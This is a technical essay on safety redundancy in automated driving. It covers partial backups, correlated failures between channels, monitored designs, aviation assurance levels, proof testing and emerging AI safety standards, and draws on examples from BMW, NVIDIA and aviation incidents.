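The ε² result depends on a Fallback that can do the whole job. Suppose it cannot cope in a share *u* of situations, perhaps because it does not understand roadworks. The car turns to the Fallback with probability of about 2ε, half of the time because the Primary is wrong and half because the Guardian has rejected a good proposal. The total error is then about

2ε*u* + 3ε²

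With ε at 10⁻⁴ and *u* at 0.05, the first term is 10⁻⁵. The car is then wrong about once in 100,000 situations instead of three times in 100 million, which is over 300 times as often, even though the Fallback can handle 95 percent of situations. To keep the added error no larger than 3ε², *u* would have to be at most 0.00015.

The partial Fallback still makes the car ten times as reliable as the Primary alone, but it loses the steep improvement that comes from squaring a small number, and most of the saving in testing. Reliability is worse if the Primary's mistakes cluster in situations the Fallback can't handle, which also lowers capability coverage. If half of the mistakes occur there, the error rises to about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, little better than having no backup.

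### What a small correlation does

Correlation between failures can do as much damage as gaps in the Fallback. The correlation coefficient, ρ, is 0 if the failures of two systems are independent and 1 if the systems always fail together. If each fails with probability ε, both fail with probability

ε² + ρε(1 − ε)

The table gives the results for two systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours.

| ρ | Chance that both fail, per hour | Hours between joint failures |
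|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 million |
| 0.001 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 million |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 17,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 between the two systems' failures makes joint failures about 100 times as frequent as they would be if the systems failed independently, though most researchers would dismiss a correlation that small as negligible. At a correlation of 0.6, adding the second system less than doubles the time between failures.

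When failures are rare, the correlation ρ is approximately the share of one system's failures in which the other also fails. A full backup with a correlation of 0.1 therefore fails in about a tenth of the cases where the car needs it. A partial backup that covers 90 percent of the primary's failures does too, so for a designer choosing between them, the full backup's shared mistakes matter as much as the partial backup's missing abilities.

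Two systems' failures can be correlated even if the systems share no parts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists common causes that can defeat a monitored design, including dependence on the same external service, such as GPS, and sensors "finding similar situations difficult". Suppose one situation in 100 is hard for both systems, and nothing else connects their failures. Each system fails in 0.9 percent of the hard situations and 0.001 percent of the easy ones, or about once in 10,000 situations. They fail together about 80 times as often as ε², the rate expected if their failures were independent, because about 90 percent of each system's failures occur in the same one percent of situations.

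### Programs written apart

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before self-driving cars. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities work separately to write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

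Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million randomly generated inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. In the worst cases, eight versions failed on the same input. Programmers who had not copied each other still tended to mishandle the same unusual inputs.

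The experiment showed that using separate teams is not enough to justify multiplying failure probabilities. Comparing versions would still have caught many errors, because most inputs that made one version fail made no other version fail. The programs were small and written by students, so the factor of ten does not apply directly to a modern car.

### Neural networks trained apart

Gottschalk and colleagues ran a similar experiment with neural networks. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, and varied whether the two had the same training data, architecture and method of setting initial weights.

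The correlation between the networks' errors was 0.71 when they had the same training data and about 0.58 when they had separate data. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. In the most diverse pairs, each network was wrong on about 10 percent of the letters. If their errors had been independent, both networks would have been wrong on 1.1 percent of the letters, but a correlation of 0.58 implies 6.5 percent. On small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the correlation was higher, at about 0.65 even with separate data.

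The correlation also depended on how confident the networks were. On the one-eighth of letters where they were least certain, the correlation fell below 0.3 for pairs trained on separate data. Where they were most confident, both networks in a pair made nearly all the same errors. Some of those errors may come from wrong labels in the data, but a monitor is least likely to catch confident mistakes.

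The researchers then trained the networks to make different mistakes, by adding a penalty when one network's error was likely to mislead the other. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the combined answer by almost one percentage point. A strong penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but mainly by making the networks less accurate. Their average accuracy fell from more than 91 percent to about 72 percent.

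Giving networks different views reduced the correlation between their errors more than using different networks did. Gottschalk and colleagues gave five networks images of the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, as a crude substitute for different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.24 without any special training. Even so, they concluded that the lowest correlations they measured would reduce the test data needed by a factor of ten at most, far less than the factor of thousands expected if errors were independent.

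These networks made far more errors than would be acceptable in a car's perception system, and rare errors might be less correlated. There is a little evidence from more accurate networks. Doran and Reif's two digit-recognition networks had error rates below half a percent, and their shared errors imply a correlation of at least 0.46. But both networks saw the same images, so the result has little bearing on a camera paired with lidar.

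*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Answering test questions is very different from driving, and agreement on a wrong answer is not the same measure as ρ. Still, the finding is evidence against assuming that a second model from another company will make independent mistakes.

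### Can a company prove independence?

A company could accept that failures can be correlated and try to show that the correlation between its own systems' failures is small enough. Gottschalk and colleagues found that this takes about as much data as assuming independence was supposed to save. To get the full benefit, ρ must be no larger than about ε. With ε at 10⁻⁴, establishing this takes about 270 million observations by their formula, even if the true correlation is zero, compared with about 300 million to test the pair directly.

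The 30,000-hour test of each system can't show whether the two fail independently. If both pass, there are no failures to compare. If each system failed three times, as expected at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, a correlation of 0.1 would produce only 0.3 joint failures on average. About three quarters of such tests would show none, even though joint failures would be a thousand times as common as the company had assumed.

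Engineers could instead replay the primary's failures to the second system, as they might to measure capability coverage. To show with 95 percent confidence that ρ is below 0.01, they would need the second system to handle about 300 of these failures without a mistake, and collecting that many would take 3 million hours. By the 3/λ rule, a direct test would take just as long to show a joint failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, so replaying failures does not avoid the need for driving data.

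Test tracks and simulators can produce difficult situations much faster. They can reveal a shared weakness that engineers already suspect, such as poor detection in heavy spray, but they are less useful for ruling out weaknesses nobody has thought of.

### BMW's three sensors

BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour, uses redundancy without assuming full independence. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it, using simplified examples with numbers that are not BMW's own.

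In one example, a camera channel, a radar channel and a lidar channel each look for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three channels miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Werling and colleagues add one to each count of misses and two to the number of encounters, so that a channel with no misses is not given a failure probability of zero. The estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the channels fail independently, the chance that at least two miss is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters, a hundred times as many.

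The saving is sensitive to correlation between even one pair of channels. If the two weaker channels have a correlation of 0.1, they miss the same pedestrian in about 2.5 of every 10,000 encounters. The car is then more than 20 times as likely to fail to brake as originally estimated, and the 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal the correlation.

BMW trains the channels' neural networks on separate data to reduce such overlaps. But Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar can both fail to recognise a stationary object, because their algorithms sometimes have difficulty separating it from the background. They conclude that using different sensors can reduce the influence of common causes of failure but not eliminate it.

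They address this by measuring the sensors separately in each dangerous situation. For a stationary vehicle partly blocking the lane, they estimate each channel's detection range for stationary vehicles rather than using its average range across all traffic. They also run track experiments to find other conditions that affect several parts of the car at once. Rain, for example, can shorten the sensors' detection range and lengthen the car's stopping distance. A simulation then combines these effects.

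This is a much better basis for a safety claim than squaring an average failure rate, because it includes the correlations that engineers know about. It still assumes that the channels otherwise fail independently. The worked example also leaves out errors in estimating the lane and the car's own speed, which could mislead all three channels. The method would be harder to apply to full city driving, because engineers would have more situations to analyse for a robotaxi than for a slow system confined to motorway traffic jams.

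### When a partial channel is worth more

If all three PGF systems can do the whole job but each pair has a correlation of 0.03, the total error can reach about 9 × 10⁻⁶. That is almost the same as the total error with the partial Fallback, which could not handle 5 percent of situations but failed independently. At higher correlations, the partial Fallback could be the safer choice. A company that extends a system's coverage by reusing the same training data, sensors or software may therefore gain less than it expects.

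Simulations in *The Safety Shell* (2023) point to the same conclusion. The design runs several driving channels in parallel and switches between them according to the risk of their planned paths. In some tests, the researchers gave two channels faulty models of the surroundings at the same time. Adding a third channel with limited abilities still clearly improved the car's ability to keep driving. Because the faults were artificial, the tests show what a limited channel can do when two others are wrong, but not how often two channels fail at once.

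### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA's driving system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, DRIVE AV, uses an "end-to-end" AI stack, which learns from large amounts of data, for the core driving. A classical safety stack runs in parallel, which NVIDIA says adds "redundancy and safety guardrails". Rule-based software and a learned driver should share fewer design faults than two neural networks trained on similar data.

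Whether this is full redundancy depends on what the classical stack can do alone. On its product page, NVIDIA calls it a "safety-certified perception and planning stack", which suggests that it can plan a path as well as check one. In describing its robotaxi software, NVIDIA lists rule-based functions including perception, automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning, blind spot monitoring and collision warning, but none of the functions it names would take a passenger to the destination.

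NVIDIA also says that its Alpamayo model, which runs on the end-to-end stack, supplies the reasoning needed for unusual situations. If the classical stack could handle those situations equally well, there would be little reason to add the model. The classical stack is therefore probably a thin backup, though it may be able to both brake and steer around an obstacle.

| Part | What NVIDIA has disclosed | What remains unknown |
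|---|---|---|
| Functions | Both stacks perceive the road and plan | Whether the classical stack can complete a trip |
| Sensors | The vehicle platform has redundant and diverse sensors | Which sensors each stack uses, and whether they share any processing |
| Chips | The in-car computer handles perception, sensor fusion and decisions | Whether each stack has its own processor and power supply |

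Whether two stacks fail independently depends as much on the parts they share as on the differences in their software. If they use the same cameras, low sun could blind both, and if they run on one processor, its failure would stop both. NVIDIA's robotaxi software has a layer that isolates safety-critical functions, so that a fault elsewhere can't reach the vehicle's controls. This isolation can contain a software crash, but it can't keep a chip running without power. NVIDIA's software also provides a shared scheduler and sensor interface, and an error in either could affect every program that relies on it.

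These gaps are less serious in the CLA than they would be in a robotaxi, because the CLA's system is Level 2 and a human driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. NVIDIA can sell the classical stack as additional protection without showing that it can replace the AI. But the company also offers DRIVE AV as a route to Level 4, where there is no driver to take over. To support a claim of full redundancy at that level, NVIDIA would need to show that the classical stack can finish the trip, and how often that stack is right when the AI is wrong.

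## What a simpler backup makes easier to verify

Engineers need to replay about 300 of the primary system's failures to show that a second learned system shares no more than one percent of them. A thin backup is attractive partly because an argument about its design might replace most of that evidence.

The argument for a thin backup depends at each step on conditions that a self-driving car may not meet. According to this argument, a backup that does little can be simple, and engineers can verify a simple backup, along with the monitor and the switch, to a high standard by established methods. The AI would then no longer have to be trustworthy, because these trusted parts would catch its failures, and its developer could hold it to a lower standard.

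### How simple is a thin backup?

Suppose a brake-only backup has three inputs: the car's speed (256 possible values), the distance to the nearest obstacle (4,096), and the state of the brakes (8). A computer that tests 1,000 combinations a second can test all 8.4 million or so in 2.3 hours. A greyscale camera image with a million pixels and 256 shades has 256^1,000,000 possible values, a number about 2.4 million digits long. No test could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

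The example leaves out the hardest part, which is finding the distance to the obstacle. Perception Simplex analyses its obstacle detector mathematically, but only under stated conditions and for obstacles above a certain height. A program that remembers earlier inputs also has far more states to test.

Backups also tend to grow. The Space Shuttle's backup grew about eightfold as NASA gave it more of the flight to handle. A backup that pulls a car over instead of stopping it in its lane may need a neural network to judge whether the shoulder is clear. The claim that backups are simple therefore holds best for those that stop the car in its lane, which is one of the worst places to leave it.

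### Verified against what?

Aviation's record is good evidence that engineers can verify conventional software. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, which checks whether an implementation meets its safety requirements. Engineers verify software mostly through code reviews, automated code analysis, and testing. These methods are slow and expensive but well understood.

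They trace the failures that did happen to the requirements. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, nobody had properly addressed the danger that a single faulty sensor posed to one of its flight-control functions. A simple design makes it easier to check a program against its requirements, but helps less in deciding whether those are the right requirements. A backup could meet a requirement to stop within 50 metres every time and still be dangerous, because it could stop the vehicle on a railway crossing.

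Monitors have the same weakness. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a 1997 American Airlines flight whose crew was trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible, and so as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor followed its requirements and triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays for a while when the crew most needed them.

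In 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge was calculating the right commands for the pumps but could not send them. A separate, simpler unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. They would instead have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier with little risk of false alarms.

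### Dividing an integrity level

ARP4754, an aviation guideline now in its second revision, gives each function a Development Assurance Level (DAL) based on how serious its failure would be. Designers can divide responsibility for meeting that level among the function's parts. For example, a DAL A function may combine a complex program at DAL C with a monitor and a backup at DAL A. The complex program can then cause a disaster only if it fails and the DAL A parts also fail to respond. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds non-binding recommendations on areas that may need clarification.

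The car safety standard ISO 26262 allows similar divisions. Designers can split an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts at ASIL B, or place all of it on one part and leave the other without a safety grade. The safety-path design in the BMW study takes the second approach, with a safety path at ASIL D and a nominal path without a safety grade.

Fenn and colleagues list what current aviation practice would require if the complex program were an AI.

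| Condition | Can AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The AI itself reaches at least DAL C | Unclear |
| The monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the AI, in all operating conditions | Unclear |
| No failure of the AI can make the monitor fail | Achievable in principle, by keeping the two apart |

The learned component must still meet the lower standard, and Fenn and colleagues knew of no agreed way to show that one has met any such standard. The designer can also claim the reduction only once. If the designer has already lowered a function from DAL A to DAL C because the aircraft has a second, independent system, a monitor inside that function cannot justify lowering the AI's level any further.

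Requiring complete detection shifts much of the burden from the AI to the monitor. A monitor that caught 99 percent of failures counted as good in the earlier failure calculation, but it would not meet this requirement. Fenn and colleagues also point out a circular dependence. The monitor may have to switch to the backup wherever the AI performs poorly, but the AI's developers identify those places while working at the lower level of rigour. If they draw the boundary in the wrong place, even a flawless DAL A monitor will switch in the wrong place. Fenn and colleagues therefore question the usual assumption that a monitor costs much less to develop than the function it monitors.

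Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such a monitor when a result is difficult to construct but simpler to check. Path planning is an example, because finding a good route through traffic takes a long search, while checking that the route stays clear of a list of obstacles takes basic geometry. Obstacle detection does not meet this condition, because a monitor can confirm that the road is empty only by looking for obstacles itself.

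Engineers can prove some things about the AI. In the drone collision-avoidance system, they used formal verification (mathematical proof about a program) to show that the neural networks agreed with the lookup table over part of their range. Fenn and colleagues also describe a method that enlarges the box a network draws around each object enough to provably contain the whole object. The proof does not cover objects the network misses, and camera-based perception has no lookup table of right answers to compare with.

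### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby put the case for a simple backup in mathematical form. One of them had worked on the assessment of the Sizewell B reactor. Its computerised primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so no one could plausibly claim it had no mistakes. It was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (events that call for protection). The secondary system was simple enough that an assessor might reasonably believe it had no design faults.

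Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if its design will never cause a critical failure. A perfect channel need not match every detail of its specification. Nobody can be certain that a channel is perfect, but an assessor can estimate the probability that it is not.

Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*_B the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state, so the system fails only if both fail. If B is perfect, that cannot happen. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. The chance that the system fails on a demand is then at most

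*p*_A × *p*_B

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has one chance in 100 of being imperfect, the result is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

Multiplying the probabilities is safe here because whether B has a flaw is settled before any demand arrives, and a flaw in B does not make A more likely to fail on a particular demand. It was unsafe for two capable systems because a situation that makes one fail is often hard for the other.

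The figure is an average, however. Suppose 100 companies each build a backup this carefully, and one of the backups is flawed. That company's system may fail once in 1,000 demands, while the other 99 systems never fail through a design fault. Every car in a fleet runs the same program, so a company that quotes 10⁻⁵ is accepting a one percent chance that its whole fleet fails up to 100 times as often.

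Assessors also have to estimate both probabilities, and a mistake that affects both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement, would make both estimates wrong. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for such common causes and suggest a value of 10⁻⁵, a limit that British nuclear assessors already use. This brings the total in the example to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If *p*_A and *p*_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Past a certain point, further work on the backup makes almost no difference to what a company can claim.

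The two probabilities need different evidence. Testing can support a *p*_A of about 10⁻⁴, which by the 3/λ rule takes about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure. For *p*_B, Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible, based on proofs, code analysis and failure-free tests. If the final tests reveal a failure, the channel is no longer a candidate for perfection and the developer has to replace it. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later relaxed the idea of perfection to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failures are so rare that they make no practical difference.

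The argument is weakest at *p*_B, which is a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody had experience of estimating it, and they chose 10⁻² to be cautious. But a company can do most of the work of supporting that claim for a simple backup by desk analysis, while a second learned system would need far more data. If the primary fails once in 1,000 demands, collecting the 300 failures to replay would take about 300,000 demands.

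To count as perfect, a backup must also never act needlessly. Otherwise a program that braked all the time would qualify, because it would never miss an obstacle. In a design where a simple monitor watches a complex channel, Littlewood and Rushby think a one in 1,000 chance of imperfection is good enough for missed failures. For false alarms, they suggest it might have to be one in a million, unless the consequences are mild or tests show that a flawed monitor would seldom raise a false alarm. The first exception would not cover needless stops in a motorway lane, because they are dangerous.

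### Perfect only within its own scope

Sizewell B's secondary system covers only frequent faults, and a brake-only backup covers only situations in which braking is enough. If a car's primary system fails in any other situation, the car is unprotected, even if the backup does its own job perfectly.

Suppose the backup covers 90 percent of demands and the primary is equally likely to fail on any demand. On the other 10 percent, the system fails whenever the primary does, which adds 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ to the system's probability of failure per demand. The covered 90 percent adds at most 0.9 × 10⁻⁵. The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, or 11 times the figure for a backup that covers everything. The table leaves out *C* and keeps the primary at one failure in 1,000 demands.

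| Demands within the backup's scope | *p*_B = 10⁻² | *p*_B = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

For a backup that covers 90 percent of demands, making a flaw 100 times less likely lowers the total by only about 8 percent. Extending the scope to 99 percent lowers it by more than 80 percent, provided the backup stays as easy to verify. But the extra functions may make it harder to verify. If the larger program has one chance in ten of being imperfect, demands outside its scope contribute 10⁻⁵ and those within it contribute 9.9 × 10⁻⁵. The total is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, about the same as for the smaller backup.

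The calculation favors the thin backup because it assumes the primary's failures are spread evenly across all driving. If half of them fall outside the backup's scope, the bottom row of the table applies, no matter how much ordinary driving the backup can handle.

### Testing a backup that is seldom used

A backup whose software has no design faults is still useless if its processor has failed unnoticed. Hardware failures in the primary usually show up at once because the primary is driving the car, but a fault in an idle backup can stay hidden until someone tests the backup or needs it.

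Suppose hidden faults occur at a rate of λ per hour and a test every *T* hours finds and clears them. A fault is equally likely to occur at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for *T*/2 hours. The share of time for which the backup is out of order, its average unavailability, is therefore about

λ*T*/2

*Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009), a French paper on industrial safety equipment, derives the same formula and uses an example λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour. At that rate, a backup that engineers test every 1,000 hours has an unavailability of 0.005, so it would be out of order in one takeover out of 200. Testing it every hour would lower the unavailability to 0.000005. The earlier calculations assumed that the backup works in 999 takeovers out of 1,000, which would require a test at least every 200 hours.

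The formula assumes the test finds every fault. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) models safety equipment under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and allows for faults that appear only when the equipment is needed. In one case, a single channel has 2.7 dangerous faults per million hours. Its self-diagnosis catches half of them immediately. A test every six months finds 90 percent of the rest, and the others stay hidden for the eight years the model covers.

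Applying λ*T*/2 to those figures gives an unavailability of about 0.0027 from the faults that the six-monthly test finds and 0.0047 from those it misses. The missed faults are only 5 percent of the total, but they cause over 60 percent of the unavailability because they last so long. Running the same test every day instead of twice a year would still miss them.

A car's backup probably has faults of this kind. A self-test at start-up can confirm that the computer runs and that the brakes respond to it, but not that a slightly misaligned radar still detects a truck in the next lane. A hot standby can help find such faults because the car can compare its output with the primary's during normal driving. If the primary reports a truck ahead and the backup does not, one of them is wrong. These comparisons are most useful with a full backup, which produces everything the primary does, because the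 car can check a thin backup only on the outputs it shares with the primary.

The surest test of the backup is a real demand. An operator could let the backup make the last stop of each day, at the depot, where a failure would do little harm. If that revealed every fault, a λ of 10⁻⁵ would give an unavailability of 0.00012. Needless takeovers caused by false alarms also test the backup, but any fault they reveal then appears in traffic.

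### When the AI changes and the backup does not

Engineers can verify a simple backup once and leave it unchanged while the AI improves, which is much of its appeal. Changing the AI doesn't invalidate the proof that the backup meets its requirements, but it may change where the AI fails, and the backup may not be able to handle the new failures.

Delseny and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in a trained model. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right answer exactly, the training data are only a sample of the world, and the training process may miss the best available solution. Retraining on new data can change the errors from the last two sources, so a network may get worse in situations its developers did not mean to affect.

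The table compares two invented updates, with all figures per million hours. It assumes that the monitor notices every failure.

| Version of the AI | Failures of the AI | Failures the backup can handle | Coverage, *k* | Failures left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 90 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Update 1 | 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Update 2 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 10 |

Update 1 halves the AI's failures but makes the car two and a half times as dangerous, because more of the remaining failures happen where the backup can't help. A company that looked only at its AI's test results would release this update. Update 2 also lowers *k*, but only because the AI has stopped making mistakes that the backup used to catch, so the car is as safe as before. Engineers should judge an update by the failures the backup doesn't catch, which neither the AI's failure rate nor *k* measures alone.

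A larger operating area can cause the same problem even if the AI doesn't change. The brake-only backup from the earlier example needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so a sensor that reliably detects obstacles up to 60 metres away is enough. If the company raises the car's top speed to 25 metres per second, the backup needs 75 metres and cannot stop for an obstacle that first appears at 60 metres, even though its code hasn't changed. New roads without a shoulder can have a similar effect.

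After retraining, engineers have to replay the new AI's failures to the backup, as well as the old set. After a change of operating area, they have to check the backup's sensing range, its stopping distance and the places where it would leave the car. Either change can also affect the monitor. A new AI that drives closer to other cars leaves less time to switch, and new sensors or computers may introduce a part that the AI and the backup share.

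Conditions can change without any decision by the company, as when a city turns a road's shoulder into a bus lane. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe, should cover how robust it is to change and how its owners would detect a change. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, notes that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and changes in their operating context. It suggests that regulators ask how a developer will detect falling performance and data drift once a system is in service.

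Developers would probably retrain a full learned backup along with the primary, and would then have to retest both systems and the overlap between their failures. With a thin backup, they can keep the proof of the program and repeat only the checks on its coverage.

### What the standards bodies have published

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three cases: an AI performs a safety function, engineers use AI to design a safety function, or a non-AI safety function protects people from equipment that an AI controls. A thin conventional backup falls under the third. The document is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

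A more formal successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is in preparation. According to BSI, its scope again includes conventional safety functions that ensure the safety of a system using AI. The comment period on a draft of its third part, a set of worked examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) explains how to apply ISO 26262 to the development of AI systems and includes an example architecture.

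Aviation is moving more cautiously. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it released further draft guidance (EASA, 2026) that extends to "advanced automation", in which a human may be remote or absent, and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The amount of evidence EASA asks for depends on how much people rely on the AI. For example, it suggests that an AI tool used by an aviation company may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. The same reasoning underlies a lower standard for a monitored AI.

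The most specific limit is in a guideline that the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together. According to their presentation on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers can use it only up to DAL C. The two bodies planned to publish in June 2026, but the responsible working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

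DAL C is also the lowest level that Fenn and colleagues' arrangement allows for an AI paired with a DAL A monitor and backup. If regulators accept the guideline, it could supply the agreed method for reaching DAL C that Fenn and colleagues found missing. An aircraft maker using a network in a DAL A function would still have to show that its monitor detects every dangerous failure of the network, which a better development process for the network does not establish.
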